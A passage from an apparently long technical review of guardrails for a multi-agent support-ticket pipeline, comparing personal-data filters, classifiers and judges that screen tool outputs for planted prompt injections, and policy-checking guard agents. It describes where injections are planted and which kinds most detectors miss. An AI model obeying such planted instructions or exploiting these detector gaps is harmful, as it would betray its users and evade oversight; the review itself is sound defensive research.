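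Zafar and Nowaczyk suggest running all three kinds of detector and combining their matches, so that an item is missed only if all three miss it. They did not test this. Combining the matches would also keep every detector's false alarms. Presidio, for example, found every date of birth in the messy set, but only 49% of the items it flagged as dates of birth were correct.

### Scanned documents

Larson and Leach tested filters on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Researchers use the collection to test software that classifies documents. A team of nine people had searched it by hand and found sensitive personal data in 15,956 documents. The data included 2,342 social security numbers, many of them on CVs and employment forms from a time when employers used the numbers to identify staff.

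The researchers used Amazon's text-recognition software to extract the text from scans of 1,773 of the annotated documents, then gave it to four detectors. Of the documents that contained a social security number, Presidio detected 97%, Google's detector 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%.

The misses came from page layout. Some detectors look for a label such as "SSN" close to the number, but on a form the label may be in a column heading far above it. On some CVs, the number appeared in brackets after the person's name with no label. A ticket pipeline would face the same problem with customers' scanned attachments.

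Coverage was a larger gap. Larson and Leach recorded eleven types of sensitive data, seven of which none of the four detectors supported: place of birth, marital or parental status, home address, home telephone number, citizenship, religion and health. Only Google's detector supported date of birth as a separate type. Some detectors can find addresses and phone numbers, but they can't tell a person's home address from the one on a company's letterhead. If a company masked every address, its agents would lose the business addresses too.

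Larson and Leach concluded that automated detection was unsuitable for their purpose and relied on hand annotations instead. Few companies could annotate a daily stream of tickets by hand.

### False alarms and the cost of masking

A filter that masks too much can make the text useless to later agents. Zhou and colleagues studied this problem in 1,000 real maths tutoring sessions, already filtered by a tutoring company with a customised version of Presidio. The company could not share the originals, so the researchers used a language model to judge each redaction from its context, and checked and refined the model's work on a sample.

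Of the 4,648 messages the company's filter had redacted, 65% had something redacted that was not personal data. In one, the filter apparently mistook the decimals in the answer to a division problem for a driver's licence number. Order numbers, prices and software error codes in a support ticket could cause similar false alarms. The filter also missed personal data in 201 messages, including 159 names.

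The researchers then replaced the real redactions with invented details and tested several detectors on the result. Presidio with its standard spaCy model had 75% recall and 25% precision, so three-quarters of its matches were wrong. It wrongly flagged 3,386 items as dates in a set with only a handful of real ones. Gemini 3 Pro, when told which messages were mainly about maths, had 76% recall and 89% precision, so it missed about as much as Presidio but wrongly flagged far less text. Its recall was 62% in the maths passages and 82% in ordinary conversation.

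Yashwant and colleagues measured speed as well as both kinds of error. They wrote a program that generated 100 short CVs for warehouse jobs, with 900 pieces of personal data to remove and 600 business terms to keep, such as skills and employers. All four of their designs received the applicant's name in advance and searched for it directly. They differed in how they looked for everything else:

| Design | Personal data caught | Median time per CV | Start-up time |
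|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Presidio, with added patterns | 100% | 37.59 ms | 5,021 ms |
| Presidio for names, regular expressions for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms | 1,417 ms |
| spaCy for names, regular expressions for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms | 1,699 ms |

In every CV, the regular expressions missed the referee's name, which the system did not know in advance and no pattern could match. The other designs take longer, but even the slowest would add only 0.4% to a typical language model call, which took about nine seconds in the workload that Yashwant and colleagues used for comparison. The difference matters more in bulk processing. For 100,000 texts of this length on one processor core, Presidio would take about 63 minutes, the spaCy design about 22 minutes and the regular expressions 20 seconds.

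The 100% results are weaker evidence than they look. The program drew the referees' names from a list of five, so the 100 CVs tested the models on only five unknown names. The applicants' names were more varied, but the designs already had them. The researchers expect all the designs to miss some items in messy real text.

None of the designs removed any of the 600 business terms, but the three that used a model needed a word list to achieve this. The model mistook "jack" in "pallet jack", a piece of warehouse equipment, for a person, so the researchers listed words that cancel a match if they appear anywhere in a supposed name. The list can also make the filter miss real names. If it includes "jack", for example, the filter will leave in the name of a referee called Jack Miller. No CV in the test included such a name.

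### A result with no leaks

Jathanna reports that SurrogateShield let no personal data through in 1,124 queries. In the same tests, its detectors missed some items, with recall of 98.7% for names, 97.6% for credit card numbers and 95.6% for addresses.

Differences in scoring could explain this. The detection test required the filter to return the exact text in the answer key, so a match that included an extra word counted as a miss even though the filter removed the data. The leak test counted a failure only if a complete value from the answer key appeared in the outgoing message, so it would record no leak if the filter replaced one part of an address and left the rest.

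When a user asks for a nearby pharmacy, SurrogateShield keeps the street in the user's address and changes the house number by two to eight, so that the answer is still useful. The altered address would pass the leak test, although anyone who reads it learns roughly where the user lives.

The result also may not hold for other text, because a language model wrote the test queries to a specification that listed the types of data SurrogateShield can detect. Jathanna chose some of the filter's confidence thresholds using the same queries, and acknowledges that this could make the results too favourable. A fairer test would set the thresholds on one group of queries and measure leaks on another.

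Even a tool that caught all personal data of the listed types would leave some people identifiable. Jathanna gives the example of a message in which the only radiologist at a hospital describes a patient with a rare condition. It contains no name or number, but a colleague could recognise the sender and perhaps the patient. Ordinary facts can also identify people when combined. Jathanna cites an estimate that postcode, date of birth and gender together are enough to identify 87% of people in the United States. SurrogateShield looks for ten such combinations, but no list can cover them all.

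### Why the results conflict

Presidio took part in all six studies, and its recall ranged from 7% to 100%:

| Study | Text | What the study counted | Presidio's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and colleagues | Synthetic records in 25 languages | High-sensitivity items | 7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Real tutoring sessions with invented personal details | 17 types of data | 75% |
| Zafar and Nowaczyk | Synthetic messy English | Types that Presidio supports | 78% |
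| Jathanna | Synthetic chatbot queries | 11 types that both filters support | 93% |
| Larson and Leach | Real scanned documents | Documents with a social security number | 97% |
| Yashwant and colleagues | Synthetic CVs | Nine items per CV, with extra rules for Presidio | 100% |

Differences in data type account for much of this range. Social security numbers have a rigid format, and Presidio found nearly all of them in every study that reported them separately. The 7% doesn't include government ID numbers, which Vats and colleagues put in their medium-sensitivity group. It mostly covers information such as religion and health, for which Larson and Leach found Presidio had no detector. A company could therefore get excellent results for ID numbers and still send its customers' diagnoses to every agent in the pipeline.

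Test results also depend on the text used. With synthetic text, researchers know exactly what the filter should find, but the text may be easier or harder to filter than real text. For example, using five tidy referee names makes a test easy, while using invented cities makes it hard. With real text, someone has to decide what counts as personal data, and if that person overlooks something, the test doesn't count it as a miss when the filter does too.

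A filter's score depends on how the test counts matches. Suppose a ticket mentions Anna Kowalski and the filter masks only "Anna". A test that accepts any overlap counts the name as found, although the surname is still visible. A test that requires an exact match counts it as missed, but it would also count a miss if the filter masked "Ms Anna Kowalski", which leaks nothing. The OpenAI Privacy Filter's F1 score fell from 0.512 to 0.171 when Vats and colleagues switched from overlap to exact matching. Neither score measures how often the filter left part of an item visible. For masking, the most useful measure would be the share of sensitive characters that remain in the text.

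### From missed names to leaked records

All the recall figures above except Larson and Leach's count individual items. A company may care more about how many records leave the filter with at least one name still in them, and that share is usually much higher. If a filter catches each name with probability r, and a record contains n names, the chance that at least one gets through is:

chance of a leak = 1 − rⁿ

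If a filter has 95% recall, which is about what Presidio achieved for names in messy text, the chance that it misses at least one name in a record containing ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This assumes that the misses are independent, so that missing one name doesn't make the filter more likely to miss the next.

| Recall per name | Records with 1 name | Records with 3 names | Records with 10 names |
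|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

If the ticket pipeline handled 100,000 email threads with ten names each, a filter with 95% recall would miss 50,000 names, spread over about 40,000 threads. The filter would need 99.9% recall to limit leaks to 1% of threads.

Misses are rarely independent in practice. A customer who types everything in lower case, for example, may cause the filter to miss every name in the thread. If each thread contains ten names and the filter has 95% recall, anywhere from 5% to 50% of threads could expose someone's name. The figure is 5% if every thread with a miss exposes all ten names, and 50% if no thread has more than one miss.

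In the CV test, the regular expressions caught eight of the nine items in each CV but missed the referee every time, so all 100 CVs leaked something, the worst possible result for that catch rate. If the misses had been independent, about 65% of the CVs would have leaked something.

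## Detecting instructions planted in data

An injection detector checks the data an agent is about to read for text meant to control the agent. This is harder than finding a social security number, because planted instructions have no fixed format and can look like ordinary business writing. A customer who writes "please close my other ticket" is making a normal request, but the same sentence in a product description would be suspicious.

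Most detectors are small classifiers trained to label text as harmless or malicious. The alternative is a task-aware judge, a general-purpose language model that receives the user's request along with the data. Companies can add either one without changing the agent. They often compare detectors by their scores on public benchmarks, but Liu found in October 2026 that those scores are a poor guide to how well a detector works inside an agent.

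### How a small classifier screens a tool output

A classifier processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can take only a limited number at once. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a pair of openly available detectors, has a limit of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning all of them. A detector that scans only the first segment will miss any instruction in the later ones.

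A boundary between segments can also cut an instruction in half. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier for unsafe text that uses overlapping windows instead. If each window holds 4,096 tokens and starts 2,048 tokens after the previous one, about four windows cover a text of 10,000 tokens. The classifier flags the whole text if it judges any window unsafe. Smaller steps give better coverage but take more computing time, and every extra window adds another chance of a false alarm.

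The classifier gives each window a score between 0 and 1, and the guardrail compares the highest score with a threshold, often 0.5. If the highest score is below the threshold, the agent receives the output unchanged. Otherwise, the guardrail drops the output, or stops the task and asks a person. Scoring is fast. According to Hugging Face's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, which reproduces Meta's description, the smaller model classifies 512 tokens in 19 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and the larger one takes 92 milliseconds.

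A classifier's scores depend on its training examples, from which it may learn misleading patterns. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that detectors had learned to treat certain words as evidence of an attack. Two leading detectors of the time flagged a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore". In the ticket pipeline, a customer who asks the support team to ignore an earlier message could trigger the same false alarm.

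Meta reduced this problem partly by narrowing its detector, Prompt Guard 2, to flag only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The previous version had a separate label for any text that might cause a model to follow an unintended instruction, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. The narrower definition excludes planted requests that don't openly contradict those earlier instructions.

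### Judges that know the task

Some tool outputs contain instructions that the agent should follow. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that uses a grammar checker. The checker might return an instruction to simplify complex sentences, which helps with the user's task. A detector that flags every instruction would block it.

Jia and colleagues sort text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that fit it, and text with no instructions. Their classifier uses the model's attention values, which measure how strongly the model connects each token in the tool output with each token in the user's request. Companies that rent a model from a provider usually can't use this method because they don't have access to the model's internal calculations.

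A task-aware judge needs no such access. Liu gave a language model the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output contained text that tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The model had to answer yes or no. Liu then turned its probabilities for the two answers into a score:

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

For example, if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The guardrail can compare this score with a threshold, as it does with a classifier's score.

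*AgentWatcher* (2026) gives its judge the task, the untrusted text, the agent's response and written rules that define an injection. The rules cover requests for extra work, questions unrelated to the task and attempts to take control. Because the judge needs the agent's response, this check runs after the agent has read the text, but it could still run before the agent acts.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on its prompt. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave one model four prompts for detecting indirect injections. The share of injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-alarm rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. With the prompt that led it to catch 93%, the model also flagged 91% of the harmless emails from one benchmark, so that prompt would be useless in a pipeline that reads customers' emails.

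### Building a test from an agent's own data

Liu tested fifteen detectors and two judges on three public benchmarks. The judges used the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The detectors were models anyone can download, some after accepting a licence. Liu did not test closed commercial products, although they make up much of the market. In November 2026, Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 products, 12 of them commercial or cloud services.

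Two of the benchmarks simulate agents at work. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, which require up to 18 tool calls each, and includes the correct calls for every task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Its agents look up and change records in a database, and each task also has a list of correct actions. τ-bench is more like the ticket pipeline, but it contains no attacks.

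The third benchmark, BIPIA, tests whether language models follow instructions planted in the text they read. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) placed malicious instructions at the beginning, middle or end of emails, web pages, tables, news articles and answers to programming questions. Liu used the emails, tables and programming answers. This material is much less like an agent's tool outputs, which are usually records, lists and short confirmations.

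Liu collected harmless tool outputs by running the correct calls from the two agent benchmarks directly in code, without a language model, on data in which nobody had planted anything. This produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data and ran the same calls again. If an output differed from its clean version, Liu labelled it as injected. A simpler method, searching each output for the exact text of the attack, had failed because AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats an output. The search labelled every example of one multi-line attack harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

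The main AgentDojo test had 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs. For τ-bench, Liu had to choose where to place the attacks, and used product names in the retailer's catalogue, which an outside seller could plausibly control. The 62 attack instructions came from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and produced 584 injected outputs. Placing the attacks in product reviews instead might have favoured different detectors.

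### False alarms on harmless data

The table below gives results for eight of the detectors at their default thresholds. Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of the task's harmless outputs.

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
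| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger model) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

Even with no attacker present, ProtectAI v2 would stop more than two-thirds of AgentDojo's tasks. The outputs that detectors wrongly flagged contained no instructions. In one banking task, for example, PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a tool's message confirming that it had updated the user's password. When Debenedetti and colleagues added ProtectAI v2 to an agent in 2024, it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

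A company could not predict these results by testing a detector on ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. The formatting of the data caused some of the false alarms. AgentDojo presents each record as a list of field names and values. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-alarm rate on the main AgentDojo test fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its recall hardly changed.

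The ranking of detectors by false-alarm rate was fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu found a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. Roughly five out of six pairs of detectors were therefore in the same order on both benchmarks.

### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Recall was much less consistent. The next table gives recall at 1% false alarms:

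| Detector or judge | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger model) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Judge using Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge using Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
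| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. The rank correlation for recall between those benchmarks was 0.01, so choosing a detector by its BIPIA score would have worked about as well on AgentDojo as choosing at random. Prismor and Sheltron nearly swapped ranks between the two agent benchmarks. The correlation there was 0.28, which was too weak to rule out chance with only fifteen detectors.

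Despite its 2.1% result, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections at its default threshold, but it also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Many of those harmless outputs scored as high as the attacks, so raising the threshold enough to let them through also let nearly all the attacks through.

Truncation can't account for most of the fall to 2.1%, because PIGuard flagged nearly three-quarters of the injected outputs at the default threshold. The detector could still have missed some attacks that came later in the text, since it reads only 512 tokens and Liu cut off anything beyond that.

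The 1% false-alarm setting somewhat favours the detectors, because Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless outputs on which he measured false alarms. A company would have to choose a threshold in advance. The setting also depends on very few outputs, since 1% of 585 is about six. A few harmless outputs with unusually high scores made the Llama judge's AgentDojo result especially uncertain, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%.

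The absolute figures would probably change in a real pipeline. AgentDojo and τ-bench return tidy synthetic records, while a company's agents might read web pages, long attachments and badly formatted messages. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt to a particular detector would lower its recall. Liu expects the relative findings to be more reliable, especially those about which detectors raise too many false alarms and the finding that detectors built for agents do best.

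An earlier comparison shows how a benchmark can mislead a buyer. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) tested detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables and called PIGuard a strong guardrail that was permissive enough to let harmless prompts through. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% in tables, but the published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless items. Those items were prompts from another dataset and had a different format from the attacks, so the test could not show how often PIGuard would flag an ordinary email or table.

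Prompt Guard 2 also performed worse on agent data than in its developer's test. Meta reported that the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, using a private collection of direct attacks in English. In Liu's tests on tool outputs, the same model caught 69.4% on AgentDojo and 57.9% on τ-bench. It still did better than most of its rivals, but it missed more than one attack in four on both benchmarks, compared with the one in 40 implied by Meta's figure.

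### What the detectors had been trained on

Liu's explanation is that detectors work best on inputs shaped like the ones in their training data. Only two of the detectors, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, had enough published training data to check this. Liu searched PIGuard's data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every harmless BIPIA text.

PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including complete emails and tables, some with attacks inserted and some without. BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none of the attacks in the test half. It also included 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

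PIGuard's developers had therefore kept the test attacks separate from the training attacks, as is usual, and Liu's figure of 95.1% comes only from those unseen attacks. When Liu included both halves of BIPIA, the figure rose only slightly, to 97.9%. Both halves plant instructions in the same way and in the same kinds of text, so even an unseen BIPIA attack would resemble the ones PIGuard was trained on. The score measures how well PIGuard handles BIPIA's type of input, but it is weak evidence of how PIGuard would handle a customer record.

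Liu ran a more direct test using the InjecAgent attacks planted in τ-bench's product names. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks, but only in short prompts, where each attack followed a generic task. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the same kind of outputs with attacks absent from that data.

Once the surrounding text changed, PIGuard apparently did no better on attacks whose wording it had been trained on than on unfamiliar ones. The comparison has only nine unfamiliar attacks and one detector, so it can't exclude a small benefit. But if PIGuard succeeded on BIPIA mainly because it had memorised wording, it should have caught the familiar attacks much more easily.

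Horizon-Labs's developers trained the detector on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched the five relevant training datasets and found no attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. The detector still had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks. These searches could find only exact copies, so they could have missed paraphrased attacks.

Fomin's experiments independently support the idea that detectors learn the form of a dataset. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples. When the training and test samples came from the same datasets, a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B gave an attack a higher score than a harmless item 99.6% of the time. When Fomin tested on each dataset after leaving it out of training, the figure fell to 91.2%. With three other models, it fell by 8 to 16.5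 percentage points.

A separate classifier identified which dataset a sample came from with 96.6% accuracy. This matters because many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. If every email in the training data is harmless, for example, a detector can score well by treating the email format as a sign of safety, but it would then miss attacks in real emails. Fomin could not show that such shortcuts caused the whole gap, because removing the ones identified in one model barely changed the result. Seven standard methods for making classifiers work on new kinds of data also failed to close the gap.

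The form of the training data does not explain all of Liu's results. Sheltron's developers trained it for agents, and it caught 95.2% of the attacks on τ-bench but only 20.1% on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2 did fairly well on both, although its model card does not mention training on agents' data. To reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text, Meta changed how it trained the model, which may have helped. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train the same detector on differently formatted versions of the same attacks.

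### The injections that most detectors miss

Liu used BIPIA's categories to find out which attacks the detectors missed. They divide planted instructions by their purpose:

- **Task-irrelevant:** to make the model do something unrelated to the user's request
- **Task-relevant:** to change how the model answers the request
- **Targeted:** to achieve a specific malicious result
- **Passive code:** to gather information from a computer without changing it
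- **Active code:** to change the computer or its data

Every detector except PIGuard missed most of the task-irrelevant instructions. PIGuard caught 93%, but its training data included BIPIA's inputs. Meta's original Prompt Guard was next best at 39%, and no other detector caught more than 20%. These instructions are often harmless in themselves, so little in their text distinguishes them from ordinary requests.

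In the other categories, Sheltron caught 87% of task-relevant instructions and 88% of targeted ones, but only 16% of active code attacks. The Qwen judge caught 61% of active code attacks and 69% of passive ones, but only 1% of task-relevant instructions. Liu had prompted the judge to look for unrequested actions or tasks, and an instruction that changes the wording of an answer may not seem like either. A broader prompt might catch more, but Liu did not test one and expects it would also raise more false alarms.

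The category of instruction that detectors miss most is not necessarily the most dangerous. In the ticket pipeline, a task-irrelevant instruction might make the summary agent produce something useless, which a manager would probably notice. A task-relevant one could be more serious, because the agent might write a normal-looking summary that misrepresents the complaint. When Yi and colleagues tested language models in 2023, task-relevant and targeted instructions also succeeded more often than task-irrelevant ones.

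Simply giving a detector more information does not fix these gaps. Sheltron can accept the user's request as an extra input, although its developers don't document this use. When Liu provided the request, Sheltron's recall on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and its false-alarm rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Liu recommends combining a detector with defences that don't depend on recognising an attack.

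### How false alarms add up over a task

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but an agent may read many tool outputs during one task. If each harmless output has probability f of setting off a false alarm, and the task involves n outputs, the chance that the detector stops the task is:

chance of a stopped task = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean outputs, its errors are independent and any flag stops the task, a task with twenty outputs has about an 18% chance of being wrongly stopped (1 − 0.99²⁰). With fifty outputs, the chance is about 39%. AgentDojo's tasks average only 3.5 outputs, so its figures for stopped tasks would understate how often a longer job is stopped.

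Like the formula for missed names, this one assumes that errors are independent. But false alarms may cluster, for example if a detector always flags the same confirmation message and stops the tasks that produce it. Depending on the clustering, a 1% false-alarm rate could stop from 1% to 20% of tasks with twenty outputs.

A company can limit the disruption by dropping only the flagged output and letting the agent continue. This works if the output is unimportant or available elsewhere. But if the dropped output is the customer's record, the cleaning agent in the ticket pipeline can't check the sender, and the ticket has to wait for a person.

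A detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% to wrongly stop no more than 1% of tasks with twenty outputs. Liu's tests are too small to show whether any detector achieves this. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but if false alarms are independent, a true rate of up to about 0.9% would fit that result. Its measured rate on τ-bench was 0.7%, which would wrongly stop about 13% of tasks with twenty outputs.

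A company would need to screen about 6,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.05%. Liu's replay method makes such a test practical because the company can run known tool calls on clean data and screen the results without paying for an agent to repeat the tasks.

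## Language models that judge against a written policy

A guard agent is a guardrail that uses a language model to compare a request with the text of a company's policy and decide whether the request breaks it. An injection detector can't make that decision, because a request can break the policy without containing a planted instruction. For example, a sales analyst might ask the ticket pipeline for the name and phone number of everyone who complained about billing this month. Whether the analyst may have the list depends on the analyst's role, the purpose of the request and the company's policy on customer data.

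### From request to decision

A guard agent needs the request or proposed tool call, the identity and role of the person asking, the relevant policy, and metadata (information about the data, such as who owns a table and how sensitive it is). The definition of a violation in *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows why a guard needs all of this. A call breaks the policy if it uses a forbidden tool, reaches a resource outside the permitted set, or fails a condition on its arguments or on the current state of the system. If the policy limits transfers to $500, for example, the guard can't detect a violation from the tool's name and has to check the amount.

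A language model can understand a policy perfectly and still miss violations if it lacks the metadata needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance restricted to HR and management, but nothing the agent can see shows this. Wu and Gong tested five models as working agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 such cases, and each model committed the violation in at least 54. A checker with access to labels on people and documents judged 93% of the agents' runs correctly, compared with 69% for a filter that used only the content. That checker applied fixed rules, but a language model would need the same labels.

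The guard must next find the clauses that apply. A short policy fits into the model's prompt, but a large company may have dozens of policies. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, trained a model that first reads a one-line scope for each policy and picks up to five, then reads those in full and judges the agent's behaviour. Its selection included the right policy about 99% of the time when there were ten to choose from, and about 97% when there were fifty. If the selection leaves out the right policy, the model may judge the behaviour against the wrong rule, even if it applies that rule correctly.

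The guard then decides on the request. Some guards can only allow or deny it, while others can approve it on conditions, such as masking the phone numbers. The guard that Shang and colleagues built has five levels of response: pass, monitor, verify, modify and block.

Finally, the guard records a reason, ideally naming the clause and the facts it relied on, so that an auditor can check the decision. The reason may be wrong even when the decision is right, because the model generates it like any other text. One of the earliest tests of a guard agent measured how often this happens.

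### Judging each request afresh

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a guard agent that turns written rules into executable checks. It receives the rules, the user's request and a log of what the working agent did. For every case, a language model retrieves similar past cases, writes a step-by-step plan, and turns the plan into a new short program using functions that the developers supply. The program runs and returns "allowed" or "denied".

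The researchers built two tests. In one, physicians, nurses and administrators ask questions about hospital data, and each role may read only certain databases and columns. The other has six rules for web tasks, such as one that forbids renting a car without a driving licence. The researchers compared GuardAgent with the same models judging directly, without writing code:

| Model and method | Hospital: violations caught | Hospital: caught, with every forbidden item named | Web: violations caught |
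|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, judging directly | 100% | 67.9% | 65% |
| GPT-4, writing code | 97.5% | 97.5% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3, judging directly | 96.9% | 91.4% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3, writing code | 98.1% | 96.9% | 94% |

When GPT-4 judged directly, it caught every hospital violation, but in about a third of cases its explanation didn't list everything the user was forbidden to see. An auditor relying on those explanations would miss some of what the user had tried to reach. Code helped with such details. For example, two hospital databases had a column with the same name, and administrators could read it in only one. A model judging in prose confused the two columns, while the program looked each one up under its own database.

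Code helped less when the model didn't connect a request with a rule, since the program then left out that rule. GPT-4 did worst on a rule about films, music and videos, because it didn't recognise that some requests fell under it.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) object in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that GuardAgent's programs guarantee nothing, because a language model writes them. Each program runs exactly as written, but nobody has checked that it matches the policy, and the model could write a different program for the same rule next time.

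*InfrastructureSentinel* (Kumar, Tripathy and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a "guardian" model instead of code to apply policies written in plain English. The system, from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, protects agents that manage data centres. The guardian checks the user's message, the agent's plan, each tool call just before it runs, and the result afterwards. It considers the user's role, the time and the state of the machines, and returns a decision with a confidence score and a reason.

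The guardian caught more than 90% of direct prompt injections but only "more than 50%" of contextual policy violations, the category closest to a guard agent's main job. A separate model that filtered requests caught 20% of the contextual violations. The overall false-alarm rate was below 10%. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many cases they used, so readers can't tell how precise these figures are. One of their test rules allows bulk deletions of more than one gigabyte only at weekends. A few lines of code could enforce that rule every time by checking the deletion's size and the date.

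### Translating the policy once

The alternative is to use a language model once, to turn the policy into checks. A person reviews the checks, and ordinary code then applies them to every request. The same request always gets the same answer, and the company doesn't pay for a model call each time. But if the translation leaves out a rule, the guard will miss every violation of it until someone notices the omission.

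*The AI Agent Code of Conduct* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a system that extracts rules from an AI application's design documents and source-code prompts. One model copies out policy statements word for word and sorts them into acceptable inputs, unacceptable inputs, acceptable outputs and forbidden outputs. A second model removes any statement that is misquoted or in the wrong category. The first stage also arranges the rules in a tree that follows the structure of the documents, and a later stage adds examples. The system then turns the tree into a prompt, which security engineers approve, reject or send back for changes. At run time, a language model still makes the decision, using the approved prompt.

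In Kholkar and Ahuja's comparison, the extraction missed many of the rules that security engineers had written for two applications. OpenAI's o1, the best of four models, found 53% of the requirements for a human-resources application and 19% for a security one. None of the others found more than 18% for either. The engineers nevertheless deployed both policies after minimal changes. Missing rules are harder to notice than mistakes in a draft, so a reviewer may need to compare the draft with the original documents line by line.

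With GPT-4o as the judge, the finished prompts correctly classified only 68% to 73% of the test inputs and outputs. The tests used 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application. The published accuracy figures don't separate missed violations from false alarms.

*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a system, AudAgent, that translates a privacy policy into code and checks whether an agent handles data as the policy promises. Four language models each read the policy and list the types of data it covers, how the company collects them, why it uses them, who receives them and how long it keeps them. AudAgent keeps an entry only if at least three models agree on it. It then builds a state machine for each type of data. This small program follows the data from collection to use and disclosure, and raises an alarm at any step the policy doesn't allow.

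Suppose each model judges an entry correctly with probability α, independently of the others. If m of M models vote to include the entry, and it was equally likely to belong or not beforehand, the probability that it belongs in the policy is:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − α) ÷ α)^(2m − M))

If four models are each right 80% of the time, an entry that three of them vote for has about a 94% chance of being correct. This assumes that the models make errors independently, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation, since models share training data. If all four misread an ambiguous sentence the same way, the vote would make the mistake look certain. Voting can also discard correct entries. Only DeepSeek found a category of temporary chat data in the retention section of OpenAI's policy, so the vote removed it.

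AudAgent flags any sensitive type of data it detects that its translated policy doesn't cover, so a permission lost when the policy is translated causes a false alarm rather than a leak. This is more cautious than the Indian data-governance system described earlier, which rated unlisted combinations of data as low sensitivity.

Other weaknesses come from the policy text and the data detector. Privacy policies often justify data use with phrases such as "to provide and improve our services", which no program can test. AudAgent instead makes the simpler check of whether the agent used the data again during the task. It also relies on Presidio to find the data. In two tests of 100 samples each, Presidio found 75% and 52% of the personal data, and a state machine can't follow data that Presidio missed.

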